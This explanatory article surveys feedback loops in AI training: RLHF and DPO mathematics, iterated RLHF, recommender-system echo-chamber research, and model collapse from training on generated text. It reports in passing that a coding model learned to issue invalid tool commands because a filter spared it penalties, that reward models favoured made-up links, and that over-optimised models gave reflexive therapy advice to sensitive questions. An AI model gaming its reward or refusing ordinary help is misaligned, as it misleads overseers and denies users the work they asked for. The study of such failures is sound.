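# Degenerate feedback loops in AI models trained on feedback about their own outputs

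## How a deployed model comes to shape the feedback it is trained on

Companies that run chatbots improve them partly by training them on people's reactions to their answers. Because the model produces those answers, it helps determine the data that will train its successor. This cycle is called a feedback loop. Well before ChatGPT, Sculley, Holt and colleagues warned in *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* that live learning systems often end up influencing their own behaviour, and that this influence is harder for engineers to spot when it builds up gradually. Companies run the loop because it usually makes the model better, but it can also push the model into an extreme or very narrow state that its designers did not choose. A loop that does this is called degenerate.

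A round of the loop begins when a user asks a chatbot, for example, how to word a complaint to a landlord. The chatbot writes an answer and the user presses thumbs-up, or it writes two and the user picks the better one. The company gathers thousands of these choices and trains a second model, the reward model, to predict how well people will like an answer. It then adjusts the chatbot to score higher with the reward model and releases the adjusted version, which writes the answers that users rate next. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the training half of such a round in a real product. An April 2025 update to GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down data to the signals that reward or penalise an answer.

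### From ratings to a new policy

This training changes the policy, which is the language model seen as a probability distribution over responses to a prompt. Developers usually start with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains the model to imitate example responses. People then rate the model's responses. For InstructGPT, an early instruction-following model, OpenAI hired 40 contractors to write example responses and rank the model's own (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*). Preference data are records of which response people liked better, or whether they liked a single response. Developers train a reward model on these data, then use reinforcement learning to train the policy to score well with the reward model. The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Recipes have since gained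 more stages and more data, as the book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes, but they still include these parts.

Getting from choices to scores takes an assumption about how people choose. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model, which gives each response y to a prompt x a score r(x, y) and sets the probability that a person prefers response A to response B at

P(A preferred to B) = exp(r(x, A)) / [exp(r(x, A)) + exp(r(x, B))]

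Only the gap between the scores matters. If the scores are equal, the choices split evenly. If A scores 1 point higher, 73% of choices go to A, and if it scores 3 points higher, 95% do. Training adjusts the reward model so that its scores make the recorded choices as probable as possible.

The policy could now simply chase the highest score, but the reward model is only an estimate, and a poor one for responses unlike those it learned from. So developers subtract a cost for straying. In the standard form that Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, set out, training looks for the policy π that maximises

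expected reward − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Here π_ref is a reference model, normally the SFT model. KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, the average over π's responses of the logarithm of π's probability divided by the reference model's. The strength β sets the price of each unit of divergence, and the whole second term is the KL penalty. This problem has an exact solution:

π(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) × exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

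where Z(x) is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to one. In words, the best policy is the reference distribution with every response reweighted by the exponential of its reward.

A small example shows how strongly β affects the optimal policy. Suppose 60% of raters prefer answer A and 40% prefer B, and the reference model produces the two equally often. The Bradley-Terry gap is then about 0.41. With β = 1, the optimal policy gives A and B in the same 60-to-40 proportion as the raters' preferences. With β = 0.1, it gives A about 58 times as often as B, so the model almost always gives the answer that a mild majority prefers, even though the ratings contain no errors.

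Rafailov and colleagues say the KL penalty keeps the policy near responses that the reward model can judge and stops it from collapsing onto single high-scoring answers. In practice, the penalty can be very small. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), Bai, Jones and colleagues at Anthropic set its weight at 0.001 and said it might be unnecessary. Their KL divergences typically stayed below 100, so the penalty lowered the reward by less than 0.1 points. A difference of 0.1 points raises the chance that a rater prefers one response over another from 50% to about 52.5%. At that weight, the optimal policy would give almost all of its probability to the top-scoring answer. Their policies presumably didn't do this because training stopped long before the optimum.

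Rafailov and colleagues introduced direct preference optimisation (DPO), which doesn't use a separate reward model. DPO rearranges the solution above so that the score is computed from the policy's own probabilities relative to the reference model's, then trains the policy to fit these scores to the recorded choices. It aims at the same optimum, so the same arithmetic applies to a loop that uses DPO.

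### One pass or many rounds

The effects described so far can occur in a single round of training on a fixed set of preference data. A policy trained this way may learn to exploit flaws in its reward model, but it cannot change what the raters see, because they have already finished. Ouyang and colleagues pointed out that the rating and training steps could repeat indefinitely, but most of their comparisons came from models that had only had supervised fine-tuning, so their raters saw relatively few outputs from models already trained on feedback.

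In iterated RLHF, each round's policy generates responses, people compare them, a new reward model is trained on the comparisons, and a new policy is trained against that reward model. Laboratories repeat the process because a reward model becomes less reliable as the policy changes. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) explains that training moves the policy away from the distribution that supplied the preference data, so the reward model ends up scoring kinds of responses that were absent from its training data. This makes over-optimisation more likely, where the reward model's score keeps rising but real quality stalls or falls. *Llama 2* (2023) reports that Meta's engineers encountered this problem while building a chat model. Reward-model accuracy can degrade quickly without examples from the newest model, so they collected comparisons in weekly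 batches and gathered fresh ones before each new round of tuning.

In an early example, Bai and colleagues collected their helpfulness data in three tranches. The first held 44,000 comparisons of answers from a model without RLHF. For the second, a reward model picked the best of several samples, most often 16, and crowdworkers compared the selected answers, which added 52,000 comparisons. For the third, crowdworkers compared answers from RLHF policies, and the team trained new reward models and policies on the old and new comparisons together. They repeated this roughly weekly for about five weeks, adding 22,000 comparisons. Their reward models had been growing less reliable as scores rose, which they attributed to a shortage of very good answers in the data, and a policy trained to score highly can readily supply such answers.

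To check that the gain did not come simply from having more data, the team trained two policies with identical settings on datasets of equal size, one drawn entirely from the first tranche and the other in equal parts from all three. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the second policy, which is decent evidence that data on better outputs help. The comparison does not isolate the effect of the weekly rounds, because the mixed dataset also contained the best-of-16 comparisons and the composition of the workforce had shifted during the project. It also measured which answers people liked, and people can prefer a policy's answers even as those answers grow more alike. The team worried about this loss of variety, since RLHF tends to lower a policy's entropy, the spread of its probability over different responses, and a less varied policy produces less varied material for the next round. To partly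 counter this, they deployed several snapshots at once, from different stages of training and different rounds.

Bai and colleagues trained a new policy in each round, and Wolf and colleagues note that they went back to the same initial model every time, so a quirk could pass from one round to the next only through the data. Other developers continue training from the latest policy. If they also measure the KL penalty from that policy, the reweighting compounds. After n rounds with an unchanged reward, the optimal policy is the original reference distribution multiplied by exp(n × r/β). Ten rounds at β = 1, each of which looks moderate to the people running it, turn the 60-to-40 split into 58 to 1, the same result as a single round at β = 0.1.

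Rounds have also become shorter. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues report in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that Cursor, which makes AI coding tools, turns users' reactions into rewards and can ship a new version of its Composer model as often as every five hours. Cursor says it takes 1.5 to 2 hours to release a version of Tab, a model that offers suggestions to programmers, and collect the next batch of data. Consumer products also go through such cycles, though longer ones. In *CharacterFlywheel*, Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026) took Meta's social chatbots through 15 versions.

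### What makes a loop degenerate

The word "degenerate" comes from research on recommender systems, the software that picks which videos or products to show. Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues (2019), in *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems*, represented a user's interest in each item as a number that can change with every recommendation. They called the interest weakly degenerate if it keeps reaching points arbitrarily far from where it began, and strongly degenerate if it also stays away. Probabilities are bounded, so for a language model "degenerate" has to mean, more loosely, an extreme or very narrow state that the designers did not choose. Repeating the loop is not enough by itself to produce such a state. Pagan, Baumann and colleagues (2023), in *A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases*, reviewed 24 papers on automated decisions and concluded that feedback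 loops can perpetuate, reinforce or even reduce a bias.

Three failures in chatbots deserve separate study. One is narrowing, where the policy concentrates its probability on fewer and fewer kinds of response. Early in their project, Bai and colleagues found that many of their models gave the same exaggerated reply, such as advice to seek therapy, to any remotely sensitive question. They traced this to over-optimisation for harmlessness and partly fixed it by training on more prompts about helpfulness, so the case illustrates a narrow policy but not a feedback loop that produces one.

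The feedback loop can also amplify early errors. Crowdworkers on the same project often preferred answers containing web links that did not work. A reward model that learns this preference will favour made-up links, and the policy will produce more of them. Raters may soon be choosing between two answers that both contain made-up links, and those comparisons provide no evidence against inventing them.

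The remaining failure, lock-in, can occur without any error. A phrase or a way of opening a reply may gain a small advantage by chance, and further rounds of training may make it permanent.

### Where the model affects its own data

A model influences its preference data at four points. Pagan and colleagues classify loops in a similar way, by the part of the system that a decision feeds back into. Separating the points is useful because a fix for one may not fix another. For example, showing people more varied answers does not address the loss of users who have already left.

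**Which responses exist to be rated.** People can rate only what the system showed them, and the gap this leaves in the data is called exposure bias. Pagan and colleagues give the example of a hiring algorithm that learns about the skills only of candidates the firm hired. Bai and colleagues tested their reward models on two human-written replies to a question about how US presidential elections work. One was an admission of ignorance, and the other was a fluent account with errors in it. The reward models strongly preferred the fluent one, which the team thought might be because they had been trained only on model-written text. Exposure bias mainly drives amplified early error. Once the policy stops producing a kind of answer, nobody rates it, so a reward model that undervalued it gets no new evidence. Exposure bias also contributes to narrowing, since raters have little to choose between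 when answers are nearly identical. To counter this, Meta's team drew the two responses in each *Llama 2* comparison from different versions of the model and varied the randomness of the sampling.

**Which responses developers keep.** Many pipelines also select some of the model's outputs and train the next version to imitate them. The selection can be done by people, which is called curation, or by a reward model. To train one version of *Llama 2*, Meta's engineers kept only the top-scoring samples from the previous version. The new model improved overall but had more trouble writing rhyming lines. The engineers say that bringing back the best samples from all earlier versions fixed the problem, though they give no figures. This kind of selection mainly causes narrowing. It also passes on habits, because imitation copies everything in an example, including traits that didn't affect its selection.

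Developers also filter preference data before training on it. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that Meta trained the model in six rounds and discarded pairs whose two responses annotators had found similar in quality. Bai and colleagues likewise left out the weakest preferences. This makes training cleaner but removes the evidence that two different answers were about equally good. At Cursor, a filter created a perverse incentive. The company at first discarded cases in which Composer had issued an invalid command to a tool, so the model was never penalized for invalid commands and learned to issue them on tasks where it would probably fail. Jackson and colleagues fixed this by counting invalid commands as bad examples.

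People who read a lot of a model's prose may acquire a taste for it. In *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences*, Wei, Xie and colleagues (2026) studied a simplified model in which users' tastes drift towards the average of what the model produces. If each version trains only on outputs that users picked, an output that starts with a large enough advantage in both the model's probabilities and users' tastes eventually displaces all others. Mixing in enough reference data, meaning data from outside the loop, removes this dependence on the starting point. The drift leads to lock-in because raters who might have objected to a habit now prefer it. The proof does not show how strong this drift is among real chatbot users. Bai and colleagues offer only a hint. When the scores of some older models shifted, they listed as one possible reason that their crowdworkers had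 grown used to better models.

Users whom a model serves badly may stop using it, and then they no longer rate it. *Group Retention when Using Machine Learning in Sequential Decision Making* (2019) analyzes this mathematically, using speech recognition as an example. People for whom the software makes more errors are more likely to leave, and under certain conditions each retraining on those who remain worsens the imbalance between groups. This amplifies early error in a way that is hard to detect, because average ratings can rise as dissatisfied users leave. Paid raters have less reason to leave over a bad answer, so the effect should matter most where feedback comes from ordinary users. But relying on paid raters may let very few people set the standard. When Bai and colleagues chose which of their first crowdworkers to keep, about 20 people had produced some 80% of the data.

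## What recommender systems showed about such loops

Recommender systems also learn from feedback on their own choices, and researchers have studied their loops for longer than those of chatbots. A video site shows a user a few videos, records her clicks, retrains on them and picks the next ones. Proofs and simulations mostly predict that this loop narrows what people see. Studies of real platforms have mostly found smaller effects, partly because they measured something different.

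### How a user's interest can run away

Jiang and colleagues modelled a single user. At each step t, the system serves her a few items. Her interest in item a, written μ_t(a), is large and positive if she likes the item and negative if she dislikes it. Her clicks depend on her interest, and they have two effects: the system updates its estimate of what she likes, and the experience may change what she likes. Over all items, her distance from where she began is

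‖μ_t − μ_0‖ = √( Σ_a (μ_t(a) − μ_0(a))² )

Weak degeneracy, in which her interest keeps straying arbitrarily far from its start, means that with probability 1

lim sup ‖μ_t − μ_0‖ = ∞ as t → ∞

Strong degeneracy, in which it also stays away, means that with probability 1

lim ‖μ_t − μ_0‖ = ∞ as t → ∞

Jiang and colleagues kept apart two effects that critics of recommender systems often run together. An echo chamber, in their usage, is what repeated exposure to an item does to the user's interest in it. A filter bubble is just the system's selection of a limited range of items. To study the echo chamber alone, they imagined a system that has one item and serves it for ever. There is nothing to select, so any drift comes from the user's own reactions:

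μ_{t+1} = μ_t + f(μ_t, ξ_t)

Here ξ_t is fresh random noise at each step, and f can be almost any function.

Theorem 1 gives conditions for weak degeneracy. For some level of interest, the next step must always have a chance of going up when interest is at or above that level, and a chance of going down when it is at or below it. A continuity condition keeps these chances from approaching zero within any bounded range. From anywhere in such a range, a long enough run of moves in one direction would take the user's interest outside it, and such a run has at least some fixed positive probability. The steps continue indefinitely, so her interest leaves the range with probability 1.

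These conditions are so mild that they hold even when a fair coin toss decides whether an interest rises or falls. Weak degeneracy therefore doesn't require reinforcement, and we learn little about feedback from finding it in a model.

For strong degeneracy, Theorem 2 also assumes that no single step exceeds a fixed size, and that the average step is above some positive number ε once interest is high enough and below −ε once it is low enough. Under these assumptions, a strong enough like or dislike of an item grows stronger on average, and the user's interest goes to plus or minus infinity with probability 1.

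The proof doesn't establish whether real people behave like this, which has to be tested empirically. In a simpler version without noise, each step multiplies the interest by 1 + k and adds a constant b. If k is above 0, interest grows exponentially. If k is between −2 and 0, interest settles at −b/k no matter how often the system serves the item. A negative k better describes a listener who tires of a song after hearing it too often.

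### Why accurate prediction speeds up the process

When interests do reinforce themselves, the system's choices affect how fast they become extreme. Jiang and colleagues simulated a system that chose from a pool of 100 items and served five at each of 5,000 steps, and they averaged the results over 30 runs. Starting interests lay between −1 and 1. The user clicked on an item with probability 1/(1 + exp(−μ)), where μ was her interest in it, so an interest of 1 gave a 73% chance of a click. A click added δ to her interest in the item, and not clicking subtracted δ. The value of δ was drawn at random for each item, between −0.01 and 0.01.

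When δ is positive, interest rises after a click and falls otherwise, which meets the conditions of Theorem 2. Jiang and colleagues apply the theorem to every item, but about half have a negative δ, and for those, interest moves back towards zero on average. Interest should diverge only for the items with a positive δ.

The team compared five systems, listed here from the fastest degeneration to the slowest.

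| System | Which five items it serves |
|---|---|
| Optimal oracle | Those with the largest δ, which reinforce fastest |
| Oracle | Those the user currently likes best, which it knows exactly |
| Thompson sampling | Those that come out on top when it draws a random guess at each item's click rate, in line with the clicks so far |
| UCB (upper confidence bound) | Any it has never served, then those with the best click rate plus a bonus for being rarely served |
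| Random | Any five |

Every system except the random one soon narrowed to the five most strongly reinforced items. The oracle degenerates quickly because its predictions are right. It serves what the user likes best, she probably clicks, and her interest rises further. The items that reinforce her interest fastest tend to become her favourites over time, and serving them is then also the quickest way to drive her interest to an extreme. The optimal oracle also collects the most clicks in the long run, so a company that measured only engagement would rate its most degenerate system as its best.

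Exploration, which means deliberately serving items that don't look best, can also speed up degeneration. When Jiang and colleagues added a little random noise to the oracle's scores, interests degenerated faster. Without noise, the oracle had kept serving items that happened to start with high scores, and the noise led it to serve others that reinforced interest faster. More noise slowed degeneration again, but even fully random serving didn't prevent it.

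With a fixed pool, design can only slow the process. Preventing it means never serving any item too often, which requires a constant supply of new items. A system that serves five items per step has made 5t servings by step t. If the pool grows more slowly than t, the average number of servings per item eventually exceeds any cap, so the pool must grow at least linearly.

A linearly growing pool does not prevent degeneration if the system keeps returning to the same items. In a test over 10,000 steps, both oracles degenerated with such a pool, while Thompson sampling stopped degenerating. UCB and random serving seemed to stop even when the pool grew only with the square root of time, but the test may have been too short to tell, because each of the 600 items had been served only about 83 times on average by the end (50,000 servings in total), and each serving moves interest by at most 0.01.

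### Narrowing without any change in taste

*How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility* (Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt, 2017) describes a simulation of 100 users. Unlike the user in that model, these users had fixed tastes, so any narrowing had to come from the recommendations. Ten new items arrived at every step, and each user picked one item per step, based on both her own fairly accurate estimate of its value and its place in the recommended list.

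The team tested four ordinary recommenders. One ranked items by popularity, one by content and one by the choices of the user's social network. The fourth used matrix factorisation, which infers hidden dimensions of taste from past choices. For comparison, the team also tested random recommendations and ideal ones based on users' true tastes. They averaged all results over ten random seeds.

In one condition, the recommenders trained once, after 50 start-up steps, and then ran for 50 more. In the other, they began after 10 start-up steps and retrained on all the data so far at each of the next 90. Chaney and colleagues measured similarity by pairing each user with the one the system rated most similar, then dividing the number of items both had chosen by the number either had chosen. After a single training, the pairs became slightly more alike than under ideal recommendations and then drifted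 back. With repeated training, the pairs grew steadily more alike under every system but the random one, and users did not get correspondingly more value from their choices. The users who got the least value were generally those whose choices had converged most.

This is good evidence, within a simulation, that repeated rounds of training do harm that a single round doesn't. The comparison is imperfect because the systems that trained once also started with five times as many steps of data that no algorithm had influenced. But a preliminary test also supports this conclusion. When the team reweighted the training data to correct for the influence of earlier recommendations, users' choices became less alike and more valuable to them.

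Mansoury, Abdollahpouri and colleagues (2020), in *Feedback Loop and Bias Amplification in Recommender Systems*, started from real data, about a million ratings that 6,040 people had given to 3,706 films on the MovieLens site. They ran three algorithms for 20 rounds. In each round the algorithm recommended films, simulated users accepted some of them, and the team added these choices to the data. A short calculation shows why popularity should snowball. Suppose the data hold D ratings, and recommendations add K more, for films whose average popularity is higher by θ. The average popularity in the data then rises by

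K × θ / (D + K)

and the next recommendations start from that higher average. As long as an algorithm favours popular films at all, each round pushes the average up.

The simulation supported this. Over time, all three algorithms recommended more popular films and covered less of the catalogue. The recorded tastes of women, who had supplied about a quarter of the ratings, changed more than men's, and the two groups' profiles converged. Mansoury and colleagues point out that these are changes in the record, and that people's real tastes need not have changed at all. However, whether the simulated users accepted a film depended only on its position in the list. Real people skip films that don't appeal to them, which would probably slow the drift.

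In *Echo Chambers in Collaborative Filtering Based Recommendation Systems*, Noordeh, Levin and colleagues (2020) ran another MovieLens simulation, with the loop about as closed as possible: users accepted every recommendation and rated it exactly as the system predicted. Variety, measured as the average distance between films in a space of descriptive tags, fell about 7%, from 6.75 before the loop began to 6.30 by the tenth round. The researchers also searched for ratings that a single user could enter to regain variety, and found none that helped much.

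Other research suggests that recommenders widen what individuals consume. *The Diversity Paradox revisited* (Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues, 2026) offers an explanation for the conflict. Its simulations, based on Amazon purchases and Last.fm listening records, varied how often users took a recommendation instead of choosing for themselves. Users who followed recommendations more often could end with a wider range of consumption. But at any fixed rate of following, each user's range shrank over time, whichever algorithm made the recommendations. Comparing users at a single point in time can therefore suggest that recommenders widen consumption even when each user's range is shrinking.

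How often the simulated users followed recommendations mainly affected the level of diversity, not its long-term path, so it is doubtful that the recommender caused all of the decline. When these users chose for themselves, they drew 80% of their options from popular items and their own past favourites, a habit that itself narrows choice.

### Recommenders built on language models

Newer recommenders use language models to write profiles of users, generate extra training data or choose which items to recommend. In *EchoTrace*, Park, Lee and Lee (2026) ran one system of each kind through five periods on data about films, books and local businesses. They retrained the systems after each period, treating every recommendation as something the user had consumed. They call this a stress test, not a realistic deployment.

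The two systems that used language models to prepare training data favoured popular items more than real users did, and across the systems this bias generally grew over the periods. The system that let a language model pick the items started out favouring popular items no more than real users did, but 4% of its film recommendations, 7% of its book recommendations and 13% of its business recommendations weren't in the catalogue.

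On the film data, that system's users also split into two groups, and the distance between the groups' internal representations grew from 3.73 to 9.29. The groups barely differed in their favourite genres or in the popularity of the items recommended to them. A conventional recommender in the same loop showed little or no such separation. Park and colleagues suspect that the model had come to rely on its own earlier output. For 86–92% of users, the model gave the most attention to an item that the system had inserted into their history. When real choices replaced half of the inserted items, that share fell to 45–65%.

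The attention figures are weaker evidence than they look. Real choices made up half of the new items, so one would expect a share of roughly one half if the model simply attended to recent items, whoever had chosen them. The accuracy results are more useful. On the film data, the system's recall (the share of users' real choices that it recommended) fell by up to 6% over the five periods in the closed loop, but rose by 24% when half of the new data were real choices. This is a small example of reference data preventing a feedback loop from degrading a model, though the language model was old and small.

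### What happened on real platforms

On real platforms, users' own choices have often mattered more than the algorithm. In *Exposure to ideologically diverse news and opinion on Facebook*, Bakshy, Messing and Adamic (2015) examined how 10.1 million US users came across news from the other political side. According to a critical summary, Social Media Collective's *The Facebook “It’s Not Our Fault” Study* (2015), the ranking algorithm removed 5% of such stories for conservatives and 8% for liberals, and users' choices about what to click cut their exposure further. The effects of ranking and user choice are hard to separate completely, because a link at the top of the feed was about 10–15% more likely to get a click than the same link at position 40.

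Google Search shows a similar pattern. According to *Engagement Outweighs Exposure to Partisan and Unreliable News within Google Search* (2022), people's search results differed only slightly and inconsistently in how much partisan news they contained, but strong partisans chose to read more news that matched their side than independents did.

In *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots*, Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2023) directly compared YouTube's recommendations with users' own choices. They had automated accounts replay the first 60 videos of a real person's viewing history. One account then continued with what the person had watched, while others followed the recommendations, for instance by always taking the top suggestion. On average, the accounts that followed recommendations watched videos that were less partisan than those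 the real people had chosen, and the gap was widest for heavy viewers of far-right material.

In a second experiment, accounts with a far-right history switched to moderate videos. Far-right suggestions essentially vanished from the sidebar within about 30 videos, though they lingered on the homepage. This shows that a deployed recommender can adjust quickly when a user's behaviour changes, instead of locking in earlier preferences. It does not rule out that the algorithm played a role, since earlier recommendations may have helped form these viewers' tastes, and YouTube had changed its system in 2019.

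The remaining possibility is that recommendations gradually change people. Liu, Hu and colleagues tested this in four experiments with 8,883 participants, reported in *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* (2025). The researchers included Chaney and Stewart, who had warned of homogenisation based on their simulation. In three of the experiments, people chose videos about gun control or the minimum wage on a replica of YouTube. After each video, some participants saw three suggestions that agreed with it and one that didn't, while others saw two of each.

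The slanted mix lowered the share of liberal videos that conservatives chose by 12 percentage points and raised the share that liberals chose by 6 points. But nearly all its effects on policy attitudes were indistinguishable from zero, and the two exceptions were shifts of only 0.03 and 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1. In the fourth experiment, a sequence of increasingly extreme videos had no more effect than a sequence that stayed equally extreme.

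These large, careful experiments make it hard to believe that a slanted feed quickly radicalises most of its viewers. They are weaker evidence about loops, because participants watched at most five videos, for about 23 minutes on average, and nothing they did retrained the system. In Jiang and colleagues' simulation, too, no single serving moved interest by more than 0.01, and the extremes came from thousands of repetitions. Liu and colleagues accept that months or years of exposure might have effects they could not detect.

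*Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization* (2025) summarises field studies from around the 2020 US election, in which algorithms strongly affected what people saw and engaged with but had limited short-run effects on their attitudes. Barlacchi and colleagues cite other field studies in which recommendations reduced the variety of people's listening over time.

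### What carries over to language models

A chatbot's answers can narrow even if no user changes her mind, because effects on users' behaviour are enough to create the feedback loop. The small effects on political attitudes are therefore little reassurance. The simulations with fixed tastes are a closer parallel, because exposure bias drives their loops and also affects chatbots. Even a reward model that predicts people's choices perfectly does not prevent narrowing, just as the oracle's perfect knowledge did not.

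A chatbot's loop is harder to reverse in one respect, because a chatbot has no catalogue. *Recommendation with Generative Models* (Deldjoo, He and colleagues, 2024) explains that a traditional recommender filters items that already exist, while a generative model can create new ones. When a recommender stops showing a film, the film stays in the catalogue, and an engineer can show it again at any time. A chatbot has no such store of answers. Once it has almost stopped giving a certain kind of answer, the probability of that kind may be so low that no realistic amount of sampling produces it, and developers then have to get examples from an older model or from people.

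Even a chatbot that can generate any text may not supply the endless stream of new items that Jiang and colleagues' argument requires. When a chatbot repeats itself, it usually repeats a trait, such as an opening phrase or a readiness to agree, and seldom a whole answer. A model can put the same trait into a million different answers. Jiang and colleagues allow an "item" to be a whole category of things, and if the categories are traits, the pool of items may hardly grow however many new sentences the model writes.

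The other large difference is that a recommender selects separately for each user, whereas a chatbot's users typically share one set of weights. One person's video feed can narrow while the site as a whole still shows a wide range, but when a shared policy narrows, every user is affected. The closest counterpart among recommenders is the popularity list, which gives all users the same ranking. In Chaney and colleagues' simulation, it made randomly paired users more alike than any other system did. A dissatisfied chatbot user also has less power to change what the system produces. YouTube's sidebar adjusted to one account's new habits within about 30 videos, but one person's ratings have almost no effect on shared weights, and none before the next round of training.

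Jiang and colleagues' model describes runaway interest in a single user. Training one AI model on many users' ratings offers some protection against this, because if one person grows steadily fonder of flattery, everyone else's ratings dilute hers. That protection fails if many users' tastes drift in the same direction, which is more likely when they all read the same model's prose.

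## Loss of variety from training on model outputs without any preferences

A model can lose variety even without any feedback on its answers. In the simplest loop, a model generates text, a new model learns to imitate that text, and the new model generates the training text for its successor. Researchers study this loop mainly because chatbots' text ends up on the web, where developers collect data for later models. Studying it also shows how much variety models can lose without anyone's preferences influencing the training.

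The best-known account is *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024), which calls the process model collapse and describes two stages. Models lose rare content in the early stage, and by the late stage their output bears little resemblance to the original data and often has far less variety.

### Copying errors and rare content

Shumailov and colleagues trace the damage to three sources of error, which can compound from round to round. The first is sampling, because a finite set of outputs never represents a model's full distribution exactly. The second is limited capacity. If the data have two peaks and the model can only represent one, it will be wrong however much data it gets. The third is imperfect training, which can fail to find the best model even when the data and capacity would allow it.

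A result in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (Hardt, 2026) supports the view that finite samples are the main problem. With unlimited data and perfect training, each model reproduces its training distribution exactly, so a model that learns only from its own output doesn't change. The loss of variety comes from errors in copying rather than from imitation itself.

These errors affect rare content the most. Suppose a chatbot gives a certain answer once in 1,000 responses, and the next model trains on 1,000 responses. The chance that the answer appears in none of them is 0.999^1000, or about 37%. For an answer that the chatbot gives once in 100 responses, the chance is about 1 in 23,000. If each model copies its training data exactly, an answer missing from the data cannot come back.

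Common answers gain and lose share by chance too, so even without any preference, the model eventually locks in to one answer and the rest disappear. Shumailov and colleagues prove that this happens with probability 1, and that each answer's chance of being the survivor equals its original share. An answer that starts with 60% of responses takes over in 60% of runs, and a minority answer takes over in the rest.

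Real language models can produce sentences that were absent from their training data because they generalise, so their losses are less absolute, but some forms still vanish. Vanmassenhove (2025), in *Losing our Tail, Again*, describes machine translation systems that tend to turn the English "president" into the masculine French "président". In her team's experiments with repeated training, the feminine plural "présidentes" disappeared.

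How quickly variety disappears depends on how one measures it. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, point out that in the exact-copying model, the number of rounds before only one answer survives grows in proportion to the amount of data. With web-scale data, they estimate, people could train trillions of models before noticing the onset of this loss. More data does not protect rare answers in the same way. An answer expected to appear once in the training set has a 37% chance of being absent from the next one, whether the set holds a thousand responses or a trillion.

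### The Gaussian case

The arithmetic is easiest to follow for a bell curve, or Gaussian distribution. Draw n numbers from a curve with variance σ², fit a new curve to them, draw n numbers from the new curve, and repeat. Maximum likelihood, the standard way of fitting, picks the curve that makes the drawn numbers most probable. Its centre and variance are

x̄ = (1/n) Σ x_i

s² = (1/n) Σ (x_i − x̄)²

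The fitted centre lies in the middle of these particular numbers, so on average they are closer to it than to the true centre. The fitted variance therefore comes out slightly too small:

E[s²] = (1 − 1/n) σ²

After t rounds, the expected variance is (1 − 1/n)^t times the original. With n = 100, each round removes on average 1% of the remaining variance, so about 37% of the original is left after 100 rounds. With n = 1,000, about 90% is left after 100 rounds.

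The centre also moves. After those 100 rounds with n = 100, its expected squared distance from the starting point is 63% of the original variance, exactly equal to the variance lost. If the process runs long enough, the curve shrinks to a spike, typically about as far from the original centre as a single random draw would be.

The 37% is an average over many runs, raised by a few that happen to keep much more of their variance. A typical run keeps only about 13%. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) argues for judging collapse by single runs, because developers can't afford to train a large model many times and average the results.

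Shumailov and colleagues' theorem shows that the variance goes to zero with probability 1 even with an unbiased estimator. The theorem uses the variance formula that divides by n − 1, so the expected variance never falls. But random changes multiply from round to round, and a 10% rise followed by a 10% fall leaves 99% of the starting value. The average stays up only because the variance becomes very large in a few runs.

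### Language models trained on their own text

Shumailov and colleagues also tested a language model, Meta's small OPT-125m. They fine-tuned it on Wikipedia articles, then had it continue each 64-token block of the training text for another 64 tokens. These continuations became the training set for the next model, which started from the same pretrained weights. They measured each model's perplexity on real articles. Perplexity is roughly the number of tokens a model's prediction is split between at each step, so lower is better. The first fine-tuning lowered it from 115 to 34.

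When models were trained on generated text, perplexity rose, then fell and settled 12.5–50% above the first model's level, according to Schaeffer and colleagues, who examined an earlier version of the paper. With a random 10% of the original data kept in every round, the models degraded only slightly. The outputs moved towards text to which the first model already assigned high probability, but later models also produced text that the first model would never have produced. Given a passage about medieval church towers, the ninth model in the chain produced a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours.

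Briesch, Sobania and Rothlauf (2023), in *Large Language Models Suffer From Their Own Output*, trained a model with 10.6 million parameters on 10,000 true logic expressions, such as "not (True and False)". They chose logic expressions so that a computer could check the outputs. In each of 50 rounds, they trained a new model from scratch and drew 10,000 expressions from it. When each model was trained only on the previous model's output, the share of true expressions dropped by about 20% at first, then recovered, and by round 6 every expression was true.

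Variety collapsed at the same time. The team measured it by the number of edits needed to turn one expression into another, relative to their length. This measure fell steeply from the start, and by round 39 the model could produce only one expression. The number of distinct expressions held steady until about round 10, so counting them would not have revealed the early decline.

The loop was probably amplifying whichever kind of expression, true or false, was already in the majority, so the rise in correctness doesn't mean that such loops favour truth. When Briesch and colleagues started with only false expressions, the outputs became entirely false. Of five runs that started with an even mixture, two drifted towards true expressions, one towards false ones, and two stayed balanced over ten rounds. The sampling temperature of 0.8 probably helped the amplification, because a temperature below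 1 makes a model favour its likelier next tokens. In a simple two-way choice, that setting turns an 80-to-20 split into 85 to 15 after one round and about 99 to 1 after five.

Both experiments are early ones, and their models were tiny by current standards, but similar failures still appear in newer experiments with image generators. In *A Markovian View of Iterative-Feedback Loops in Image Generative Models*, Vats, Crandall and Goree (2026) trained each new generator from scratch on pictures made by the previous one. Handwritten digits stayed recognisable but turned into repetitive templates. Photographs of more varied objects lost most of their recognisable content within five rounds. Correct but monotonous output, as in the logic experiment, is therefore more likely when the material is simple.

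### Sampling an answer or picking the likeliest one

Temperature matters because it changes the data the next model is trained on. *Data Feedback Loops* (Taori and Hashimoto, 2022) illustrates this with photographs of women who work in healthcare. Suppose two thirds are nurses and one third are doctors, and nothing in the pictures distinguishes them. A model that always gives its best guess labels every woman a nurse, which makes the next dataset more lopsided. A model that samples from what it has learned labels two thirds of them nurses, which keeps the proportion the same.

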